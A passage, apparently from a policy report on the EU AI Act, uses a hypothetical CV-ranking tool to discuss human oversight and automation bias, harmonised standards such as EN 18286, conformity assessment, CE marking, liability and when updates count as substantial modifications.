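Article 26 sets no minimum time per file or maximum workload and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. An authority could argue that a recruiter who must clear thousands of files in a day lacks the "necessary support", but this is not explicit in the text. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidelines on deployers' duties in 2026, and workload would be a sensible subject for them.

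### Two people for biometric matches

Remote biometric identification systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced the match and the people who verified the match.

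The word "separately" matters because the second check catches fewer errors if the first influences it. If each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will accept only 1%. If the second checker copies the first half the time, both will accept 5.5%. The software should therefore hide the first verdict until the second checker has decided. Even then, two people looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake.

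EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police who search recorded material for a particular suspect still generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

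### Experiments on automation bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran an experiment in a setting close to the ranking tool's. They recruited people online in the United States and got usable data from 528 of them. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check.

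The first round included no advice. In the other rounds, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. When severely biased, it recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With severely biased advice on well-paid jobs, about 90% of the time they favoured the group that the AI favoured, whether white or non-white. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

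Because the four main candidates were about equally good, a participant who followed the AI made no obviously bad choice in any single round. The bias is visible only across many decisions. This is a serious problem for oversight that reviews files one at a time, and a good reason to compare group totals from the logs as well.

Other research suggests people can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer and could change it after seeing advice. Switching to incorrect advice from an AI counted as automation bias, and it happened in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, participants rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A recruiter who distrusts the ranking tool could therefore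 make its results worse.

Automation bias varies with the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four without used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The 90% figure may therefore be too high for professional recruiters choosing a future colleague, although Wilson and colleagues found no significant effect of hiring experience. But a recruiter who has to confirm thousands of rejections quickly is in much the same position as an online worker paid by the task.

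Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An employer that tests how much its recruiters rely on a tool only in the first week may learn little about how much they rely on it in the sixth month.

### Which interface changes help

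There is less evidence on remedies than on the problem. The most practical finding comes from a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the ranking tool requires a written reason for overruling a rejection but not for confirming it, reviewers will be less likely to correct wrong rejections. The provider should ask for a reason in both cases or in neither.

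Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, depending on their type, and help more with difficult tasks, according to the earlier research that Wilson and colleagues review. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports the improvement named in its title. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a weak measure on its own, because participants should agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct.

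Wilson and colleagues also tried a test of unconscious associations between race and status. When participants took it before choosing candidates, their choices shifted by about 13% against the stereotype. No individual comparison was statistically significant, so the result is promising but tentative.

Warnings alone are unlikely to prevent automation bias. In some conditions, participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still shifted their choices heavily towards them. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but a recruiter can be aware of it and still defer to the AI. Recording her own view first should help in principle, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy. The provider would still need to test whether this works with its own tool and users.

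### Reviewing 7,600 rejections

Vendors often reassure customers that a person makes the final decision. Under Setting A, the ranking tool rejects 7,600 of the 10,000 applicants, 400 of them wrongly. One recruiter would need about 63 hours, or eight working days, to review the rejections at 30 seconds each. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had roughly twice as long per CV. The recruiter also has to stay alert for an error that occurs in about one of every 19 files.

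Four imaginary reviewers show what the check could achieve:

| Reviewer | Rejections overturned | Qualified applicants rescued | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Overturns 400 files at random | 400 | About 21 | 94.7% |
| Finds half the errors, but also overturns 5% of the correct rejections | 560 | 200 | 92.6% |
| Makes no mistakes | 400 | 400 | 94.7% |

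The third reviewer raises the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist from 80% to 90%, but she also adds 360 unsuitable files to it. Another 200 qualified people are still left off. If she marks applicants down for career breaks as much as the tool does, many of those 200 may be people with career breaks.

The human check is therefore another component with its own error rate, and calling the system safe because a person checks its output assumes that this rate is low. An employer cannot establish that from the log alone. The perfect reviewer and the random one agree with the tool equally often, so tracking only overrides would not distinguish them.

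It could find out by mixing CVs with known answers into the queue. If the recruiter reverses the rejection of 25 of 50 qualified test applicants, her true detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%. Few compliance checks include such a test. Buscemi and colleagues propose seven oversight checks. All are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over, and none measures how many errors operators catch.

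*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, separately examines the gender fairness of the AI's recommendations, of recruiters' assessments of those recommendations, and of recruiters' choices when they skip the recommendations. An employer that did the same could see whether its recruiters were correcting the tool's bias or adding their own.

The employer could instead have a recruiter use the 63 hours to read only the 1,000 files just below the cut-off, at nearly four minutes each. If half the errors were among those files, one in five would belong to a qualified applicant. She would still need the random sample of low-ranked files to find any of the other 200 errors, which would be further down the list.

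### Accountability and appeal

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes beyond catching errors in bulk. Wilson and colleagues list accountability, and reasoning that people can challenge, among the grounds for keeping humans involved. A recruiter can explain a decision, answer for it and reverse it. An applicant who complains that the tool overlooked her certificate also tells the recruiter where to look, so five minutes on her file are far more likely to reveal the mistake than 30 seconds on each of 7,600 files.

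Article 86 supports this kind of review by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems with a listed use, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Telling the applicant only that she ranked 5,204th would hardly be enough. The employer should be able to tell her that the tool found no forklift certificate, that this put her below the cut-off, and whether a recruiter opened her file before confirming the rejection. It can do so only if the tool recorded those facts.

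It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. Article 113 postpones the high-risk duties but does not mention Article 86, so read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply to listed uses until December 2027, so an employer could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain yet. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

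The reply justifies having a person in the process, but it does not show that the person makes the system safe. Article 86 entitles applicants to an explanation if they ask for one, but not to a new decision. Most of the 400 wrongly rejected people have no way of knowing that they were qualified enough for the shortlist.

Accountability also requires more than naming a person in the log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, under which responsibility for a system's behaviour must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A recruiter with 30 seconds per file barely meets that condition. The managers who set her workload and the vendor that designed the review around it are mainly responsible for the errors she misses.

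## Standards, quality management and proof of conformity

A vendor that has tested its ranking tool, built the logs and written the instructions still has to prove that the tool complies with the Act before selling it. From December 2027 that proof will consist of a technical file, a conformity assessment, a signed declaration and a CE mark. Vendors may choose their own methods, but most would rather follow a harmonised standard than defend those methods to an authority. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), an interview study of 23 organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

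The route from the legal text to the CE mark has seven steps:

1. The legislators set an essential requirement, such as automatic logging.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on it.
3. A committee drafts the standard, interested parties comment in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
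5. The provider builds and documents its system, using the standard or another method.
6. The provider or a notified body assesses whether the system conforms.
7. The provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for a listed use, registers the system.

By October 2026 one AI standard had passed the fourth step.

### Who writes and checks the standards

CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that accepted the Commission's request, are private organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts draft the standards.

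In a reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings and explain the Act, but do not vote or draft. Once the committee delivers a standard, the Commission checks it against criteria agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources.

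In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials applied these criteria to every draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. These problems were substantial, so it is unsurprising that the committee missed both that deadline and the extended one.

In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The drawback is that most experts see a draft only when it is nearly finished. The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but the one on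 risk management is now due in March 2027.

The table takes its numbers and titles from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, and adds later news about EN 18286. "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft. The middle column matches each title to the provision it mainly supports.

| Standard | Provision | Status |
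|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Article 17 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Article 9 | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18284, quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283, managing bias | Article 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Article 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Article 13 | Draft |
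| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Article 14 | Draft |
| prEN 18281, evaluating computer vision | Article 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment framework | Article 43 | Draft |

The data sheet is from July and covers only the committee's major projects. These do not include a general standard on accuracy and robustness, although such a standard could be more useful to the vendor of a ranking tool than one on computer vision.

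The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after it was adopted. If the risk management standard is published on time and citation again takes about three months, the Commission will cite it around June 2027. Vendors of recruitment tools would then have roughly half a year to adapt before Article 9 applies to them. Any further delay would shorten that period, because the amended deadline does not depend on the standards being ready.

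As a fallback, the Commission can use Article 41 to write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It did not say what it would do if the finished standards failed its review.

### What a citation changes

A standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. After that, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider who uses another method to meet those requirements has to show that it meets them.

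The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. If the Commission cites the logging standard and the ranking tool's vendor follows it, authorities will presume that the logs satisfy Article 12. The vendor still has to show that it examined its training data for bias under Article 10. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements that part covers.

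The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal. A provider therefore needs to follow the Journal even after it has built its system to the standard.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, applies to the company rather than the AI system. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for how the company develops, checks and maintains its products. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard was approved in June, while Digital Policy Alert gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The Commission then cited it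 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

According to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, the standard covers setting up, running, maintaining and continually improving a quality management system. The contents list of an earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, suggests the order of work. The provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply, decides which products and activities the quality system covers, writes a compliance strategy and sets rules for its documents. Management then adopts a quality policy and assigns roles, responsibilities and authority.

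Article 17(1) itself lists 13 elements. For the ranking tool, they might lead to entries like these:

| Article 17(1) requires | What the vendor might write down |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including how to manage changes | Who decides whether a new version needs a new assessment |
| Control and verification of the design | A second engineer reviews every change to the scoring |
| Quality control, and tests before, during and after development | The career-break and scanned-CV tests run on every version |
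| The technical specifications applied, and other means where standards do not suffice | The standards followed, and the vendor's own method for measuring recall |
| Data management | Source, labels and deletion date of every set of CVs |
| Risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting | Who reads customers' complaints, and how quickly |
| Communication with authorities, customers and others | One contact point, with a deadline for replies |
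| Record-keeping | Where each test report is kept, and for how long |
| Resources, including security of supply | A plan for the day the supplier withdraws the language model |
| Accountability | A named manager who can block a release |

Large software companies already do much of what Article 17 requires for quality management. A ten-person vendor may have sensible habits but nothing in writing, and would have to start by documenting them. Article 17(2) lets a provider scale its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

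The legal scope of the citation is narrower than the standard's publicity suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". The citation appears to cover Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. A provider should check the exact provisions in the Implementing Decision, because the European Commission described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 in a recital to its 2025 request for standards. Those articles set requirements for systems, while Article 17 sets a duty for companies.

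In either case, a vendor that follows EN 18286 perfectly gets no presumption that its ranking tool is accurate, fair or secure. The standard only requires the company to have procedures for risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The Commission assessed the standard for adoption under Article 17 of the Act and ruled it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different aims.

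ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which the organisation judges against its own objectives. Losing a large customer or missing a business opportunity counts as a risk. Article 9 covers only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor that follows the ISO process thoroughly could therefore rank a delayed product launch above the harm to the 20 qualified applicants whom the career-break gap keeps off the shortlist, a ranking that Article 9 does not allow.

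The two standards partly overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a conscientious company could find the career-break problem under either standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whereas EN 18286 is meant for providers and follows the structure of Article 17. A company certified under the ISO standard can keep its document control, internal audits and management reviews, but it will have to add what that standard lacks, such as a strategy for conformity assessment and procedures for reporting serious incidents to EU authorities. Until it does, an employer who reads "ISO 42001 certified" in a sales brochure learns little about whether the ranking tool complies with the Act.

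### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires a file that lets an authority or notified body judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents under nine headings:

1. **General description:** the intended purpose, version, hardware, interface and instructions for use.
2. **Development:** the design choices and their reasons, the architecture, the data and where they came from, the oversight measures, the tests and the cybersecurity measures.
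3. **Operation:** the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable unintended results.
4. **Metrics:** why the chosen performance metrics suit this system.
5. **Risk management:** a detailed description of the Article 9 process.
6. **Changes:** relevant changes over the system's life.
7. **Standards:** the harmonised standards applied, in full or in part, and a detailed account of the alternatives where the provider applied none.
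8. **Declaration:** a copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. **Monitoring:** the plan for following the system's performance after release.

The section on development is by far the longest. The provider must explain what the system is designed to optimise, what assumptions it made about the people affected and what trade-offs it accepted. The vendor of the ranking tool would have to record why it set the cut-off at 2,400 applicants rather than 1,520, knowing that the stricter setting misses 400 more qualified people. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which makes it harder to invent a favourable test afterwards.

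Small companies may supply the same elements on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Every provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Where a cited standard exists, a vendor can name it under the seventh heading and prove that it followed it. Where none exists, the vendor has to describe its own solution in enough detail for an outsider to judge. In December 2026 it would have to do this for all of Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15.

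### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15, and checks that the design, development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. No outsider takes part, and the provider sends the documentation to an authority only on request.

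For the biometric systems in point 1, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. A vendor of face-matching software must therefore currently use one, but may gain a choice when the remaining standards arrive. Citing a standard reduces outside scrutiny of these systems, so the Commission's review of the drafts matters more here. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

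Under Annex VII, the notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its task. It can demand further evidence, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a listed use, and continues to audit the quality management system.

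AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the assessment procedure in the law covering each product, with the AI Act's requirements added. A manufacturer can therefore have one body examine the product and its AI together, if that body is competent to assess both.

It is unclear whether any testing company has been designated as a notified body under the AI Act yet. A company applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its independence, staff and competence and then notifies the Commission. The Commission lists designated bodies in its NANDO database. In the six member states that had named no authorities by June 2026, testing companies could not apply. Face-matching vendors all need certificates by the same date in December 2027, so late designations would probably leave them queuing for certification.

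### From a requirement to a piece of evidence

Assessors, whether inside or outside the company, need to know what to check. In December 2025, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues published a mapping intended to provide this guidance before the standards were ready. They split each legal requirement into smaller operational ones, linked these to existing standards and recognised practice, and assigned verification activities to them. They then classified the activities by type of verification and by the part of the system's life cycle being verified.

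Logging is a good requirement to trace because the result is easy to check. The mapping includes tamper-evident logs as one of its checks, but the procedure and evidence below are invented for the ranking tool.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically |
| Operational requirement | Nobody can alter a recorded event unnoticed |
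| Check | Confirm that the logs are tamper-evident |
| Procedure | In a copy of the log, change one applicant's score from 41 to 71, delete a second entry and run the integrity check |
| Pass criterion | The check flags both changes and identifies the entries |
| Evidence | The altered copy, the output of the check, the software version, and a dated and signed report |
| Place in the file | Test reports under the second heading of Annex IV |

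Two competent assessors should reach the same verdict on whether a log is tamper-evident, which is the purpose of the Commission's criterion of reproducible tests. But this check doesn't test whether the vendor logs the right events. A tamper-evident log that omits the tool's version would still pass. The vendor needs a separate check for completeness, and someone has to define what a complete log must contain.

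The method also works less well for requirements less directly tied to the software. The check "Confirm that the provider has defined a fairness metric" is as easy to carry out as the log test, but a provider can pass it with a poor metric. Vendors can use the mapping to organise their evidence, but it has no legal force and an authority can ignore it.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

For the ranking tool, the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test, accepts the remaining risk and declares that the tool conforms, and its revenue depends on the outcome. Even a team acting in good faith can interpret "appropriate" too leniently when it is under pressure to release the tool.

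Defenders of self-assessment can point out that EU law has long relied on manufacturers' own assessments for many products, and that the developer knows the system best. Requiring an outside check for every listed use would also take far more notified bodies than seem likely to exist by 2027. The provider signs a declaration and accepts responsibility for it, risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, and must give an authority the file whenever it asks.

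Most of this reply depends on somebody asking for the file. Customers notice when a toaster smokes, but wrongly rejected applicants rarely know the decision was wrong. Complaints will therefore not lead authorities to the worst tools, and authorities will have to choose which files to inspect on their own initiative.

A notified body would help with careless or dishonest files, because it would catch missing tests, unsigned reports and results that it could not reproduce. It is less clear that it would do much better on the hardest question of how many errors are acceptable. It would apply the same Article 15, which sets no minimum recall, and would find it difficult to fail a vendor whose system misses 20% of qualified applicants when no standard sets a lower figure.

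Article 43 allows the Commission to move the uses in points 2 to 8 from internal control to the notified-body route, taking into account how well internal control prevents or minimises the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To justify the move, the Commission would need to know how good the self-assessed files are, which nobody can know before 2028.

### Who sits on the committee

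Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that, of 143 members of JTC 21, the group classed 55% as representing companies or consultancies, 16% as academics and 9% as civil society.

The Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. If 55% are corporate, these groups can make up at most 45%, so the two figures must cover different people or use different definitions. The surveys may differ in date or in who answered. The meaning of "independent" may also vary, since a self-employed consultant with technology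 companies as clients could count as independent in one survey and corporate in the other.

An outsider cannot settle this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations. Even the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to broaden participation, refers readers to their national standards body for details of any draft, because the projects are confidential.

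The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly convincing. Turning "robust" into a test procedure requires people who have built and broken such systems, and most of them work in companies. The Commission also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude every AI provider. But requiring disclosure would not exclude anyone, since a committee can include an engineer from a company that sells ranking tools and disclose that engineer's employer.

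Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working group. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including the network of equality bodies. These groups have modest resources. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI.

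On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission. In October the Commission had proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The legislators still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for the draft standards that matter most here.

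### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards. DIN (2026) offers the German and English draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. If all ten standards in the table were priced similarly, the full set would cost about €1,500. That is small for a vendor compared with the cost of testing, but it matters more to a works council, a journalist or a rejected applicant who wants to know what the vendor was supposed to do.

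The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the case for charging for harmonised standards. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard gains this status only when it is cited. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, while the nine drafts remain subject to the paywall and the confidentiality rules.

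That distinction makes legal sense, since a draft binds nobody, but it gives the public free access only once it can no longer influence the text. During the public enquiry, anybody can comment through a national standards body, but a small charity has to learn that the enquiry exists, obtain the draft and find somebody who can understand it. The right to request a copy also does not include the right to republish it. CEN and CENELEC still claim copyright, so a trade union could not safely post the annotated standard on its website for members.

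### Standards that set no level

Two vendors could fully comply with EN 18286 and still ship the ranking tool with different settings. One might use Setting A, which misses 400 of the 2,000 qualified applicants, and the other Setting B, which misses 800. Both would have a quality policy, signed test reports and a manager who approved the release, so the standard would give an authority no reason to prefer one vendor to the other.

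This is normal for quality management standards, which cover procedures rather than the level of quality a product must reach. A factory can follow excellent procedures and still consistently make a mediocre product. The problem would be smaller if another standard in the series set the levels, but neither the draft on risk management nor the planned standard on accuracy is likely to. A company could then meet the complete set of standards while choosing for itself every number that matters to an applicant.

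Those who favour process standards have a good but incomplete answer. No single figure would suit every use, and a fixed minimum can turn into a target that nobody tries to exceed. A written process also records decisions so that others can challenge them. If the second vendor's file shows that it knew about the 400 additional missed applicants and accepted them to save recruiters' time, an authority can challenge that reason. Without the process, there might be no record that anyone had considered the question.

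A standard could take a middle way between setting a universal threshold and regulating only process by requiring vendors to report the same measures, on comparable test data, for each kind of use. The employer choosing between the two tools would then see that one has 80% recall and the other 60%. The Commission's review criteria seem to support this approach, since they include reproducible tests and requirements on the product instead of on the company. EN 18286 could hardly meet the second criterion because it deals entirely with a company's organisation, but that reason does not apply to the drafts on bias, datasets and accuracy.

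### What the CE mark leaves open

A buyer can take the CE mark on the ranking tool, probably shown digitally on its start screen, as the vendor's assertion that the tool meets the Act. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit number follows the mark. Most tools for listed uses will have no number, because no outside body has assessed them.

**Data protection.** If a system processes personal data, Annex V requires its declaration of conformity to include a statement that it complies with EU data protection law. The CE marking does not settle whether the system complies, because internal control under Annex VI includes no GDPR check and the vendor's statement does not bind data protection authorities. The statement also covers few of the possible breaches, since the vendor cannot vouch for what the employer will do with applicants' data. The employer usually decides why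 and how to process that data, so it must have a legal basis, tell applicants what it does and delete their CVs in time.

Article 22 of the GDPR affects the ranking tool's basic design because it restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking could count as an automated decision if recruiters hardly ever look at applicants below the cut-off. The employer would then need one of the narrow grounds in Article 22, such as the applicant's explicit consent, even if the tool carried a CE mark.

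The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from manufacturers for harm caused by defective products without proving fault. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026, and these apply to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

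A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it carries the CE mark. A court asks whether the product offered the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a product can fall short even if its maker followed every standard. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one should not qualify. Another defence is that the defect was undiscoverable, but following a standard does not prove that.

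Non-compliance, on the other hand, helps the claimant. If she shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes the product was defective. Once she has made her claim plausible, she can also ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and a manufacturer that refuses to disclose it faces the same presumption. The technical documentation is an obvious request. For example, a boiler manufacturer whose combustion software caused a release of carbon monoxide could have to disclose its own signed test reports.

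The applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly rejected can claim almost nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a lost chance of a job, and a recital states that discrimination and pure economic loss do not by themselves give rise to liability under the directive. She would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or national rules on fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

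## Updates, agents and monitoring after release

A CE mark applies to the version of a system that the provider assessed, but providers keep changing AI systems after release. The vendor of the ranking tool might retrain it every month, move it to another language model or start selling it for promotion decisions. From December 2027, the vendor will have to work out whether each change invalidates its old assessment.

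### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act calls a change that requires a new assessment a "substantial modification". In the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, a change after release is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose.

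The provider must then repeat the conformity assessment, even if only the current customer will use the modified version.

The word "affects" leaves room for argument. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes a recital that sets a lower threshold, requiring only that a change "may affect" compliance. The recital's examples are a new operating system or software architecture. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, sets a higher threshold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that under the guide, a software update creates a new product only if it alters the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, it also creates a new kind of hazard or raises the risk, and the product then goes on the market or into service. An update that only makes a product safer would not meet this test. The Act has no such exception, although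 a provider could argue that an improvement does not "affect" compliance in the relevant sense.

### Planning for a retrained model

Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. A vendor that retrains its model in-house once a month may not have a system that "continues to learn", but planned changes fall outside the definition of a substantial modification anyway. The technical documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with their effect on performance and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. For the ranking tool, the plan might look like this:

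| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| What may change | The model's learned parameters, once a month |
| What stays fixed | The purpose, the CV fields the tool reads, the type of model and the size of the shortlist |
| New training data | Applications that recruiters assessed without seeing the score, with their source |
| Tests before each release | Recall of at least 78%; a career-break gap below 10 points with 95% confidence; recall of at least 75% on scanned CVs |
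| Comparison | The version originally assessed, as well as last month's |
| If a test fails | Keep the previous version in use and investigate |
| Approval | A named manager signs the test report |

Comparing each new version with the original prevents gradual decline. If the plan only barred recall from falling by more than one point a month, recall could drop from 80% to 68% in a year. The tool would then miss 640 of the 2,000 qualified applicants instead of 400, although every version had passed. The vendor also needs fresh test data periodically, or it will end up tuning the tool to one set of CVs.

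A plan that allowed any change that passed the tests would hardly count as a detailed description. Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, particularly with generative AI. A sensible plan therefore covers routine changes and leaves the rest for reassessment.

### Three changes to the ranking tool

Monthly retraining within the plan needs no new assessment. But the plan does not cover the release of a version with a career-break gap of 14 points. A vendor that released it would be making a substantial modification, because the tool would no longer meet the threshold set under Article 9.

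A new underlying language model is harder to classify. The vendor should treat the replacement as a substantial modification unless it had already tested and documented that particular model. Passing every test in the plan isn't enough to show that compliance is unaffected, because the file also contains evidence about how the old model responded to manipulated CVs and whether its explanations matched its scores, which may not hold for the new one. Ferrario describes providers waiting for new certificates after such a change, but this applies only where a notified body is involved. A recruitment vendor assesses itself, so it has to repeat the assessment but doesn't have to wait for a certificate.

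The tool's intended purpose changes if the vendor sells it to help employers choose whom to promote. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and under the recital a system with a new purpose counts as a new system. The vendor needs a new assessment even if it doesn't change the code, because evidence about outside applicants is of little use in judging how fairly the tool ranks existing staff.

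### When a changed system is still the same system

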